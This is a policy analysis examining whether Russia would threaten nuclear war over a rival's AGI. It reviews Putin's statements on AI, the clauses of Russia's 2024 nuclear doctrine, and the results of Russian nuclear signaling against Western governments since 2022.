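After the summit with Trump and Xi in November 2026, Putin said that the three had discussed the threats from AI, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Trump had mentioned only Xi when he talked about guardrails, so he and Putin may have understood Russia's part in the conversation differently. As the headline indicates, Putin also claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI. A leader trying to convince Washington that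 he was desperate enough to risk nuclear war would have to give nearly the opposite impression.

### Has any official threatened nuclear war over AGI?

In the statements from 2017 to 2026 described above, no Russian official calls a rival's AGI a threat to Russia's survival or suggests that Russia might answer it with nuclear weapons. Russian generals, members of parliament and television hosts make many threats, and one not covered here may well have included AI. But neither idea is a theme of Putin's speeches, which are the best guide to official Russian policy.

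The silence is more significant because Russian officials usually object loudly to American technology that might weaken their deterrent. They have complained about missile defence since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In March 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defence. Those defences could have stopped only a small fraction of Russia's warheads at the time, so Russian officials evidently object to threats before they become overwhelming.

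(Missile defence was a visible programme with known sites, whereas AGI doesn't exist yet. Officials may find it harder to complain about something that they can't point to on a map.)

Russian experts have been more specific about military dangers. Vadim Kozyulin worked for years on emerging technologies at PIR Center, a nuclear non-proliferation think tank in Moscow. He has warned, including in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, that autonomous weapons could undermine strategic stability. That concern is much closer than Putin's remarks about literature and phone menus to a fear that could lead Russia to make a nuclear threat, but it is about particular weapons and doesn't depend on AGI.

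Russia also has a prominent advocate of nuclear threats, Sergei Karaganov, who for many years chaired the editorial board of the journal Russia in Global Affairs. In 2023 he argued there that Russia should be ready to strike European countries with nuclear weapons to restore the West's fear of nuclear war. His reasons were Ukraine and Western policy, not AI. Fear of AGI and support for nuclear threats therefore both appear in Russian expert writing, but in different people's work. A government that became frightened of AGI could draw on this existing case for nuclear intimidation.

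The most dramatic public warning came from Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. On the day of Putin's speech in November 2026, RBC reported in a headline that Kirill saw the development of AI as a sign of the approaching apocalypse. Kirill is close to the Kremlin, so open alarm about AI is evidently permissible in Russia. Putin has been much milder, saying in October only that the world still had to learn to live and work with AI (Vedomosti's *Путин: миру еще предстоит научиться жить с ИИ* (2026)).

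### Private alarm

Russian leaders may be more frightened than they admit. Saying in public that American AI might disable Russia's missiles would reveal a weakness, unsettle the armed forces and perhaps encourage Washington to go faster. They might prefer to say nothing until they were ready to act, and could then deliver their warning privately.

Some of the government's actions show signs of concern. In December 2025 Putin and the permanent members of his Security Council discussed additional measures to develop AI for national security and defence. He raised the subject with the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025). Two months later he created an AI commission and appointed Belousov and Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, to it. Its tasks include analysing the "key risks and threats"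 from AI and coordinating efforts to "neutralize" them, Meduza (2026) reported.

This shows that the security services are involved, but not what they are worried about. The commission also includes the finance and economy ministers, the head of Sberbank and a former Yandex executive. Putin ordered every region to set up a similar one. Governors can't do much about an American AGI, but they can deal with telephone fraud, fake videos and leaks of official data, which are probably a large part of the risks Putin had in mind. The topic he announced for the Security Council was how to develop AI for Russia's own defence.

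Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) suggests that Putin feared for his own safety after seeing what AI could do to a country's leaders. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in the first few days they killed as many as 17 senior Iranian officials in strikes that reportedly relied on AI to find targets. From 6 to 24 March, the Russian authorities shut down most of Moscow's mobile internet. The article notes that Putin began to speak actively about AI soon afterwards.

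The theory is plausible, but very little evidence supports it. The article acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence, and cites unnamed Ukrainian sources for the connection. The Kremlin gave "security" as its only explanation. Russian authorities had already been shutting down mobile internet for months, usually because of Ukrainian drones, so they had an ordinary reason to do it again. Putin had also been talking about AI for nearly nine years by then.

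If a Russian leader feared that AI would help the Americans find and kill him, he would have a strong reason to warn them against trying, and perhaps to threaten nuclear retaliation if they did. He would have less reason to demand that they stop training new models, because the systems used in Iran already existed and his fear would not be about AGI as such.

A rough calculation shows how far the public silence should change one's mind. Suppose that before reading any of these speeches somebody thought there was a 30% chance that the Kremlin privately regarded a rival's AGI as a threat to Russia's survival. Suppose also that a frightened Kremlin would keep quiet about it 40% of the time and an unworried one 95% of the time. Given the silence, the chance that the Kremlin is frightened would be

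$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.95}\approx 15\%.$$

The inputs are guesses. Someone who thinks a frightened Kremlin would almost always hide its fear would have little reason to change their estimate. Missile defence is a reason to think the Kremlin would hide its fear less often than that.

The estimate also covers only the present. Putin said in 2024 that he had not expected machines to do creative work so well, so he has already changed his mind about AI at least once. If an American company announced an AGI, he could change it again within weeks, and his earlier speeches about Russian literature would be a poor guide to his actions.

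## Whether Russia's nuclear doctrine covers a rival's AI

Russia's published nuclear doctrine doesn't mention AI, and nothing in it would permit a nuclear strike on a country merely for training an AGI. One clause would permit a strike in response to a cyberattack on Russia's nuclear command, whether people or an AI system ran the attack. Moscow could therefore readily cite the doctrine to warn a rival not to attack, but it would have almost no basis there for demanding that the rival stop an AI project.

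Russia's declaratory doctrine, its public statement of when it would use nuclear weapons, is a short document that Putin signed on 19 November 2024 to replace one from June 2020. The official English version is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Paragraph 8 allows for later adjustments, but Putin doesn't appear to have made any. On 2 December 2026, an analysis by the Russian news site Pronedra still treated the 2024 document as in force.

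### Ten dangers and five conditions

Paragraph 15 lists ten "military risks" that might grow into a threat of aggression, and that Russia's nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter:

- (a) an adversary's nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them
- (b) its missile defences, shorter- and intermediate-range missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers
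- (c) a build-up near Russia of forces that can deliver nuclear weapons
- (d) the development and deployment of missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space
- (e) nuclear weapons on the territory of non-nuclear states
- (f) new or larger alliances that bring military infrastructure closer to Russia
- (g) attempts to isolate part of Russia, for instance by blocking vital transport links
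- (h) attacks on hazardous sites that could cause an environmental or social disaster
- (i) large military exercises near Russia's borders
- (j) the uncontrolled spread of weapons of mass destruction and of the technology for making them.

Paragraph 19 lists five conditions under which Russia might actually use nuclear weapons:

- (a) it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or an ally
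- (b) an adversary uses weapons of mass destruction against Russia, an ally, or Russian forces abroad
- (c) an adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response
- (d) an attack on Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity
- (e) it receives reliable data that a massed attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has crossed the border.

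An item on the list of dangers is a reason for Russia to keep its nuclear forces ready, and perhaps to enlarge them or issue warnings, but it isn't grounds for using them. The five conditions only make nuclear use possible, and the president decides each time. TASS points out that the text doesn't distinguish between strategic and tactical weapons, so the same conditions apply to one small warhead and to an all-out strike on the United States.

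### What changed in 2024

The earlier version, in the translation by a research organisation that works for the US Navy, CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), was more restrictive in most respects:

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for answering a conventional attack | "The very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | A "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
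| Countries that the threshold covers | Russia | Russia and Belarus |
| Dangers | 6 | 10 |
| Conditions for use | 4 | 5 (massed air attack is new) |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | No rule | Counts as a joint attack by both |
| Purpose of nuclear weapons | "Exclusively" deterrence | Deterrence |
| Compliance with arms control treaties | A principle of deterrence | Gone |

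The new threshold for a conventional attack matters most. If NATO seized the Kaliningrad region, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, the Russian state would continue to exist, so on a strict reading of the 2020 text, Russia couldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Under the 2024 text it could, because losing a region plainly threatens territorial integrity. It is unclear how serious a smaller incursion would have to be, because, as Pronedra notes, the public text contains no scale for "critical", such as a number of incidents or an amount of damage.

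"Sovereignty" is also a looser word than "existence", and Russian officials use it very freely about AI. Putin lowered the amount of harm that Russia must face before it may use nuclear weapons, but the clause still requires an attack with conventional weapons, as it did in 2020. An American AGI would therefore not meet the threshold just by making Russia dependent.

Most of the additions reflect the war in Ukraine. The rule about joint attacks, for example, obviously describes Ukraine and its American, British and French suppliers. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), by Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, a state institute in Moscow, lists the technological threats in the updated text: drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and anti-satellite weapons in space. All but the anti-satellite weapons were already in the 2020 text. AI is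 not on the list, although the government updated it two years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Four cases

The doctrine gives different answers for four things that a rival might do with advanced AI. This is how each compares with the five conditions for nuclear use and with the list of dangers:

| Clause | Trains an AGI | Deploys AI-guided missile defence | Disables nuclear command by cyberattack | Coerces Russia without force |
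|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19(a) Ballistic missile launch | No | No | No | No |
| 19(b) Weapons of mass destruction | No | No | Only if Moscow redefines the term | No |
| 19(c) Disruption of the nuclear response | No | No | Yes | No |
| 19(d) Conventional attack | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| 19(e) Massed air attack | No | No | No | No |
| 15 List of dangers | (a) or (j), at a stretch | (b), and (d) if in space | Not by name | (g), if it includes a blockade |

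Training an AGI isn't an attack, and it doesn't disable anything in Russia. Item (d) on the doctrine's list of dangers covers developing certain space weapons as well as deploying them, so the drafters were willing to object to development alone, but they wrote nothing similar about AI.

Moscow could still stretch two phrases in the doctrine to cover AGI. One is technology for making weapons of mass destruction, which might include an AGI able to design pathogens, especially if its developer let anyone download it. The other is "other types of weapons of mass destruction", which the doctrine doesn't define. Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said in June 2026 that future weapons would match nuclear ones in destructive power, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. If Moscow declared AGI a weapon of mass destruction, a rival's possession of it would become a danger under item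 (a). Even then, only its use against Russia would meet a condition for a nuclear response.

The doctrine would be even harder to apply to a Chinese AGI, because Moscow would first have to decide that China had become a potential adversary. Paragraph 9 directs nuclear deterrence at states and alliances that regard Russia as a potential adversary, and most of the dangers the doctrine lists are things a potential adversary might do.

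Missile defence is an easier case, since it appears twice in the doctrine. It makes no difference whether AI guides the interceptors. A shield that could stop most of Russia's missiles would be a more serious danger than today's, and Moscow would probably respond as it has before, with new missiles and loud complaints. But deploying a shield, however effective, would not meet any of the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use. This is awkward for Russia, because a working shield would harm it most before any war began.

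### The clause on nuclear command

The wording of condition (c) is broad enough to cover a cyberattack on nuclear command. The Russian text uses *vozdeystvie*, which means any action that has an effect on something. The Foreign Ministry's English version has "actions by an adversary affecting" the infrastructure, and malicious code can certainly affect it. The clause doesn't require conventional weapons, deaths or physical damage. The US Naval War College's translation, published as the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), uses the narrower word "strike", which suggests missiles or bombs. The clause is practically the same as in 2020, so Moscow didn't write it with today's AI in mind.

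The wording is loose in other ways. The phrase about disrupting Russia's nuclear response describes which sites are covered, so an attack on an essential command centre might count even if the centre kept working. Russia is supposed to have "reliable" data before it reacts to a missile launch or a massed air attack, but the doctrine sets no such standard for deciding who attacked a command network. Stefanovich notes that malicious software may be easy for non-state groups to obtain and that any state could exploit this. If criminals used an American AI model to break into a Russian military network, Moscow might well blame Washington.

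Spying is harder to classify. An AI system that found Russia's mobile missiles and submarines by combining satellite images with sonar data would endanger the whole deterrent, but finding a submarine doesn't disable it, and on a normal reading the clause would apply only after an attack. Code that an intruder has hidden in a command network but not yet activated falls somewhere between spying and attack, and a frightened government would probably treat it as an attack.

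If the cyberattack worked perfectly, Moscow couldn't order the retaliation that the clause allows. The clause is therefore useful mainly as a warning beforehand, or if the attack only partly succeeds. It also gives Russian commanders a reason to act early when their systems start to fail. But meeting its condition on paper is not enough to bring about a nuclear response, since Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian nuclear bombers brought none.

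### Coercion without an attack

Suppose a country with AGI came to control most of the technology Russia needs, used skilful propaganda to turn Russians against their government, and then told Moscow to change its foreign policy or lose access to medicines and software. Russia might lose much of its independence without a military attack.

The threat to sovereignty could easily be "critical", but neither an embargo nor propaganda is a conventional weapon in the ordinary sense, so condition (d) would apply only if the rival backed its demands with an armed attack. A naval blockade would come closer, because the list of dangers includes cutting off part of Russia, and enforcing the blockade might involve an armed attack. The text doesn't define "aggression" or "conventional weapons", so Russia could try to argue that a cyberattack on its power grid was aggression with conventional weapons.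 It would be much harder to argue this about a trade embargo.

The case for a Russian nuclear threat over AGI rests partly on the fear of this kind of subordination. If Russian leaders share that fear, the doctrine has a gap. The omission may also be a sign that they don't share it, or didn't in 2024.

### How Russian strategists connect technology with deterrence

A broader Russian idea of deterrence might fill some of these gaps. Western strategists often discuss nuclear deterrence on its own, but Russian military writers use "strategic deterrence" to mean a continuous effort to influence an opponent by military and non-military means, in both peace and war. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) traces the term's formal introduction to Russia's Military Doctrine of 2010 and cites the Defence Ministry's encyclopaedia, which defines it as a coordinated set of forceful and non-forceful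 measures to keep another side from doing damage on a strategic scale.

Paragraph 3 of Russia's nuclear doctrine describes deterrence policy as a combination of political, military, diplomatic, economic, information and other measures that rely on nuclear forces. Under paragraph 4, deterrence continues after fighting has begun, when its purpose is to stop escalation and end the conflict on terms Russia can accept. A Russian deterrence campaign might include a cyberattack, propaganda and a conventional missile strike, with a nuclear exercise to make the opponent more cautious about responding to any of them.

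Zatsepina also associates the Russian approach with deliberate ambiguity, early escalation and "reflexive control", which means feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose what you want. The Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy promoted "integrated deterrence", which also combined military, economic and diplomatic tools, so the contrast with the West can be exaggerated. But Russian thinking blurs the line between deterring and compelling more than Western theory does. If Moscow hacked an American data centre and moved nuclear weapons out of storage until a training run stopped, Russian officers could call this deterrence, although in Schelling's terms it would be compellence.

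The other important idea is strategic stability, which in the broader Russian sense covers the whole military balance. Stefanovich points out that governments present new technology as a priority when their own forces develop it and as a threat when an adversary does. Almost any new system, particularly a strategic weapon, can therefore look like a destabilising attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. In his example, Russia responded to American missile defence with new weapons, which the United States then used to justify work on its own arsenal.

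An American AGI would fit this reasoning because it would be a one-sided advantage almost by definition, at least until others caught up. Stefanovich also argues that non-nuclear weapons increasingly perform strategic tasks that once needed nuclear ones, which he says is why Russia wants arms control to cover all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. A government with this view could ask for limits on AGI on the same principle.

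Yet Stefanovich is fairly relaxed about AI. He groups machine learning with new materials and propellants as a "universal" technology, expects its main military role in the near future to be in logistics, and thinks that wide use of language models is teaching people what the models can't do. The greatest danger he sees in the overlap of space and cybersecurity is an attack on the systems that control nuclear forces, which condition (c) already covers. He doesn't discuss AGI, but one of his proposals could become relevant to it. He suggests that governments could unilaterally state what they consider always unacceptable and likely to cause rapid escalation. He means this to reduce danger, but such a statement could also serve as an ultimatum.

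Diplomats haven't officially linked nuclear doctrine to a rival's AI either. The full text of the November summit statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

### How much the silence on AI matters

One view is that this wording matters little, because Putin can do what he likes. Paragraph 20 gives him alone the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paragraph 16 makes it a principle to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response. Paragraph 7 makes the doctrine binding on all federal authorities, but the president can change it by decree. He announced the last revision on 25 September 2024 and signed it eight weeks later. Military plans may also differ from the public text. In 2024 the Financial Times described leaked Russian files from 2008–14 that gave much more specific triggers for nuclear use,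 including the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic missile submarines.

The other view is that the doctrine is itself nuclear signaling, so what Moscow leaves out is informative. Russia kept its 2010 nuclear deterrence policy secret but chose to publish the 2020 and 2024 versions. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that the 2024 changes came out of a yearlong review by a group from several ministries, which makes careless omissions less likely. Outside analysts mostly took the result as a message to the West. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, calls the revision another attempt to frighten NATO states out of supporting Ukraine and sees no greater danger of nuclear use in that war. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* likewise describes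 a strategy of intimidation. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* links the timing to an American decision that Moscow had warned would change the nature of the conflict.

Russian officials also refer foreigners to the doctrine's text. Asked in October 2026 about European fears, Peskov said the doctrine clearly set out the conditions for using various weapons and that everything in it served to protect Russia's territorial integrity and existence, according to the online newspaper Vek. This isn't entirely consistent with a principle of uncertainty, but a government can want its rivals to know what might provoke it and still leave them unsure how it would respond.

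The doctrine wouldn't stop Putin from threatening nuclear war over AGI, as the sceptics say. But its silence on AI is some evidence that he isn't preparing to do so. A threat has to reach the other side, and Moscow has repeatedly used the doctrine to get its adversaries' attention. When it wanted Western governments to worry about supplying Ukraine, it wrote the relevant situation into the text. If the Kremlin already wanted Washington to worry about building AGI, it could easily have added a line about AI.

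This is better evidence about 2024 than about the end of 2026. AI was much weaker when the ministries did their review, and more than four years passed between the two published versions, so the text may be out of date. Putin's language has since become more dramatic. Life.ru reported that on 1 October 2026 he called the limits on AI in war a question of humanity's survival, and Vedomosti quoted him on the danger of total destruction through conflict or a loss of control over technology. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026), he also insisted in that speech that nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction, which a leader preparing to make a nuclear threat would not usually say.

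### Wording that would show a change

Some amendments would mean much more than others. These are possible changes, roughly from the least to the most alarming:

| Change to the text | What it would cover | Type of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (c) names cyberattacks or AI systems | Attacks on nuclear command that it already covers | Deterrence |
| The list of dangers includes AI that can find or disable nuclear forces | A rival's possession of such a system | Mostly deterrence |
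| The list of dangers includes the *development* of AGI | Training runs and data centres | Pressure to stop, without a stated condition for use |
| Condition (d) no longer requires conventional weapons | Coercion by economic, digital or political means | Deterrence, with a very vague trigger |
| A new condition allows nuclear use if a rival is about to obtain AGI | The AI project itself | Compellence |

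The first change would only clarify the present position, though it could easily be misread as a new threat. "Development" is the word to watch for, because it would shift Moscow's objection from what a rival does to Russia to what that rival builds at home. Such language might appear first in Russia's Military Doctrine or its National Security Strategy, which cover a wider range of dangers.

If an American company announced an AGI next month, Putin would be very unlikely to wait for another yearlong review. Paragraph 21 allows him to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, and the only condition is that he considers telling them necessary.

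## What Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 have achieved

Moscow has reminded other governments of its nuclear weapons many times since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The danger of nuclear war kept NATO troops out of Ukraine and probably delayed some Western weapons. But no Russian threat has clearly made a Western government take back weapons it had supplied, lift sanctions or force Ukraine to give up territory. This record is a poor precedent for demanding that a rival shut down an AI project, though a somewhat better one for warning a rival not to attack Russia.

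These are the main cases:

| Date | Signal | What Moscow seemed to want | Change in nuclear readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Putin warns of unprecedented "consequences" and orders a special alert | No outside intervention, fewer sanctions | More staff at command posts | No NATO troops, but more sanctions and arms for Ukraine |
| September–October 2022 | Putin promises to use "all weapon systems" if necessary | An end to Ukraine's advance | Possible activity with shorter-range weapons | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson |
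| March 2023 | Putin announces nuclear weapons for Belarus | No British depleted-uranium shells for Ukraine | New storage site, trained Belarusian crews | Britain sent the shells |
| May 2024 | Exercises with non-strategic nuclear weapons | No Western troops in Ukraine or Western missiles fired into Russia | Practice only | No troops, but Washington soon allowed some strikes into Russia |
| November 2024 | New doctrine, launch of an Oreshnik missile | An end to strikes with Western long-range missiles | None reported | The strikes continued |
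| August 2025 | Medvedev alludes to an automatic retaliation system | Trump to drop his ultimatum | None reported in Russia | Trump let his deadline pass after talks with Putin |
| October 2025 | Tests of the Burevestnik and Poseidon | Unclear, perhaps fewer sanctions | Tests of new weapons | New American sanctions stayed in place |
| September–October 2026 | Written warning to NATO about Kaliningrad | No blockade | None reported | No blockade, though NATO denied planning one |
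| November 2026 | Medvedev writes that conditions for nuclear use have already arisen | An end to Ukrainian strikes on Russia | None reported | No visible effect so far |

### Telling threats from talk

Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between 24 February 2022 and 17 December 2024, or about one every eight days. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) rejects that count. He thinks most of the 135 were frightening references to Russia's nuclear strength, or gestures that involved no change in what its nuclear forces were doing. At least one episode, in the autumn of 2022, was more serious.

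He divides words into allusions and expressed threats. An allusion mentions nuclear weapons and the damage they could do, without suggesting that anyone is about to use them. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by some action, that the government may soon use nuclear weapons unless the other side does, or refrains from doing, something. He likewise divides actions into gestures, which a government wants others to notice, and preparations for use.

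Four questions help to judge how serious a statement is:

- Did the leader who can order a launch make the statement, or endorse it?
- Does it contain a clear demand?
- Do the country's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use?
- Does the leader need to act immediately to remove the danger, or to prevent an enemy nuclear strike?

He asks five more questions about actions. An action is more alarming if it is secret, hard to detect and rare, if it involves nuclear weapons themselves, and if it makes more sense as preparation for an attack than as protection against one. Secrecy is alarming because a government that means to fire would hide its preparations so that nobody could destroy the weapons first, whereas one that only wants to frighten its enemies would want them to see what it is doing.

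The answers are rarely a plain yes or no, so Perkovich suggests colour-coding them from white to dark red, with grey for missing information. His method is for judging what the sender intends, not whether a threat works, which he considers much harder to establish.

Perkovich's first example is the alert of February 2022. As the invasion began, Putin warned outsiders that if they interfered, the consequences would be "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he complained on television about Western sanctions and aggressive statements, and ordered his deterrent forces onto a "special mode of combat duty". The defence ministry said it had put extra staff on duty at command posts, but American officials saw no preparations to use nuclear weapons. Perkovich classifies the episode as an allusion accompanied by a gesture rather than an urgent threat.

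Washington responded by postponing a routine missile test so that Moscow wouldn't misread it, whereas France's foreign minister said that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. In March, Emmanuel Macron sent two extra missile submarines to sea, so that three of France's four were out at once. According to Perkovich, Macron didn't announce this but wanted the Russians to detect it.

### Autumn 2022

In September 2022 the Ukrainian army was driving Russian forces back in the Kharkiv region and pressing them in Kherson. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said Russia would use all its weapon systems if its territorial integrity was in danger. "This is not a bluff," he added. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land his army was about to lose. Moscow then counted a Ukrainian advance in those regions as an attack on Russia. Putin called on Kyiv to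 cease fire and negotiate, but ruled out returning the four regions.

According to Bob Woodward's book *War*, American intelligence agencies told Joe Biden there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukrainian targets if its lines failed dramatically and its control of Crimea was in doubt. Perkovich writes that the assessment drew on Putin's statement, the military situation and intercepted communications between Russian officers. He has also heard vague hints of activity that may have been Russia preparing non-strategic weapons. After nearly all of Russia's other nuclear threats, Western officials announced that they had detected no preparations.

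The evidence is still secret, so outsiders can't check it. Intercepted conversations between officers don't show what Putin had decided, and Moscow may have expected the Americans to listen in. People also often quote the 50% without saying that it applied only if such a collapse happened. If the chance of a collapse was one in five, the overall chance of nuclear use was at most about 10%. That would still be an extraordinary risk, and the officials who saw the secret evidence were more worried than the public.

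The Biden administration avoided making nuclear threats, and did not even use the usual phrase about all options being on the table. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in public that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and American officials spelled these out in private. According to Woodward, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart in October that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider every restraint it had observed in Ukraine. The CIA director gave a similar warning to the head of Russian foreign intelligence in November.

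Washington also looked for help from countries Putin couldn't dismiss as enemies. Xi Jinping said in early November that he opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called both "inadmissible" later that month. Putin had already backed away on 27 October, when he denied that Russia had any need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and said its hints about using them had only been responses to Western statements.

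Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson on 11 November and got most of its troops across the Dnipro river. Its lines didn't collapse and Crimea was never in immediate danger, so the circumstances that most worried American intelligence didn't arise. This makes it hard to say whether the warnings, Chinese disapproval or the orderly retreat did the most to prevent nuclear use. But Putin's threat failed to stop Ukraine from retaking a regional capital that he had declared Russian six weeks earlier.

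### Belarus, the Oreshnik and the new weapons

Russia's nuclear signals over the next three years were easier to see and less frightening. In March 2023 Putin said he would station non-strategic nuclear weapons in Belarus. He cited Britain's plan to send Ukraine depleted-uranium shells, which aren't nuclear weapons, and Britain sent them anyway. Russia built a storage site and trained Belarusian crews, and Putin said the first warheads had arrived by June, although outside analysts couldn't confirm it. The deployment added little to Russia's reach, because its missiles in Kaliningrad and western Russia already covered the same targets. It probably did more to tie Belarus to Moscow.

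In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to strike deep inside Russia with ATACMS, an American missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Putin signed the new nuclear doctrine within days, and on 21 November Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry several nuclear warheads but carried none that day. Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch, which a government planning a nuclear attack would be very unlikely to do.

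Putin then said that Russia might attack countries whose weapons Ukraine used against it. According to a summary in Kyiv Post, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged at the time that this markedly intensified Russia's campaign to discourage military aid. The institute also saw it as evidence that Russia's threats were largely rhetorical. Ukraine kept firing American missiles into Russia that winter.

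The exchange of August 2025 began on social media after Trump gave Putin about ten days to make progress towards peace or face heavier sanctions. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called each ultimatum a step towards war. He then reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to launch Russia's missiles even if its leaders were dead. Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". The Kremlin played the matter down and called for caution in nuclear rhetoric.

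Trump met Putin in Alaska two weeks later and didn't carry out his threat of major new sanctions on Russia. Medvedev probably played only a small part in this, because Trump's envoy had been to Moscow in the meantime and Trump wanted a summit. Medvedev's posts also fail the first of Perkovich's tests, because he can't order a nuclear launch.

In October 2025 Putin announced tests of two nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Trump had just imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, and he kept them. He also said the United States would test its own nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", so the tests may have made Moscow's position slightly worse.

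The same research group, the Institute for the Study of War, was more worried a month later, after the press reported a 28-point American peace plan. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 20, 2025* (2025) argued that the Kremlin was using economic incentives and nuclear sabre-rattling to win concessions from Washington without making any in return. The group may be right about Moscow's aims, but Trump wanted a peace agreement and was interested in business with Russia, so he had reasons to make concessions even without nuclear threats.

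### Kaliningrad

Medvedev was threatening Ukraine again by September 2026. Moskva 24, a Moscow news site, reported that he said Russia could strike Ukraine so hard that not one stone would be left on another, and reminded listeners of Russia's right to use nuclear weapons.

The warning about Kaliningrad later that month was more formal. Several Russian embassies said they had information that NATO was preparing an air and naval blockade of the region. The embassy in Ireland wrote that Russia would be ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons" if NATO countries tried to cut Kaliningrad off. Moscow also sent NATO a written message. According to ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026), NATO replied that its activities posed no risk to any part of Russia, and its spokeswoman condemned "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". Peskov said that Russian diplomats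 were reminding European hotheads of what Russia's policy documents said.

Putin repeated the threat himself on 1 October. He said that if Kaliningrad or perhaps other Russian territories came under direct attack, the use of all Russia's weapons would "inevitably and immediately be on the agenda" (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment*, 2026). The same day, his aide Nikolai Patrushev said Putin had given all the necessary instructions for Kaliningrad's security (Sputnik, *Putin Gives Necessary Instructions to Ensure Security of Kaliningrad Region*, 2026).

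This threat does better on Perkovich's questions than most of the others because it came from the president and NATO could tell exactly what it must not do. In *Why Putin Is Threatening Nuclear War Over Kaliningrad* (Day, 2026), two specialists explain why Moscow might mean it. Anatol Lieven of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, points out that Kaliningrad is internationally recognised Russian territory, so a blockade would legally be an act of war. He says a Russian government that didn't respond would be deeply humiliated. Thomas Graham, a former White House official, adds that the region holds major military assets and that people in some NATO countries had talked of a blockade.

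Nobody has blockaded Kaliningrad, but NATO says it never planned to, so Russia's threats may not be the reason. NATO also continued its exercises nearby. Lemon's *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* reports that a German-led exercise was due to run in Lithuania until 3 December, and that Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said the world was "inching closer" to nuclear war.

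By then Medvedev had gone further, in a Moscow law journal article published four days after the Shenzhen summit. In *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, Sanders (2026) reports that Medvedev said NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. But Medvedev added that Russia weighs all the factors and responds in proportion to the damage, and that Moscow hadn't yet seen a "direct necessity" for a strike. The Institute for the Study of War thinks he wanted Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russian territory.

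Moscow also sent reassuring messages in the same weeks. At the summit Putin had signed a statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons". Perkovich calls such messages relieving manipulations, because a government can win favour by reducing fear as well as by raising it. These reassurances also make it harder for other governments to believe the next threat.

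### Attacks that brought no nuclear response

Ukraine has attacked several kinds of target that might have provoked a nuclear response. In May 2024 its drones hit two sites in Russia's early-warning radar system, which would detect incoming American missiles. One site was at Armavir in the south, and the other was near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Damage to these radars could make Moscow fear that somebody was preparing a first strike. American officials told Kyiv they were worried, and said the radars hadn't been helping Russia's war in Ukraine. The risk of nuclear war therefore led Washington to try to restrain Ukraine, although Moscow had made no specific threat about the radars.

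Three months later Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. They took more than 1,000 square kilometres, by Kyiv's account, and held some of it for over half a year. Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had discredited the "naive, illusory concept of so-called red lines". Russia used conventional forces, with help from North Korean soldiers, to drive the Ukrainians out.

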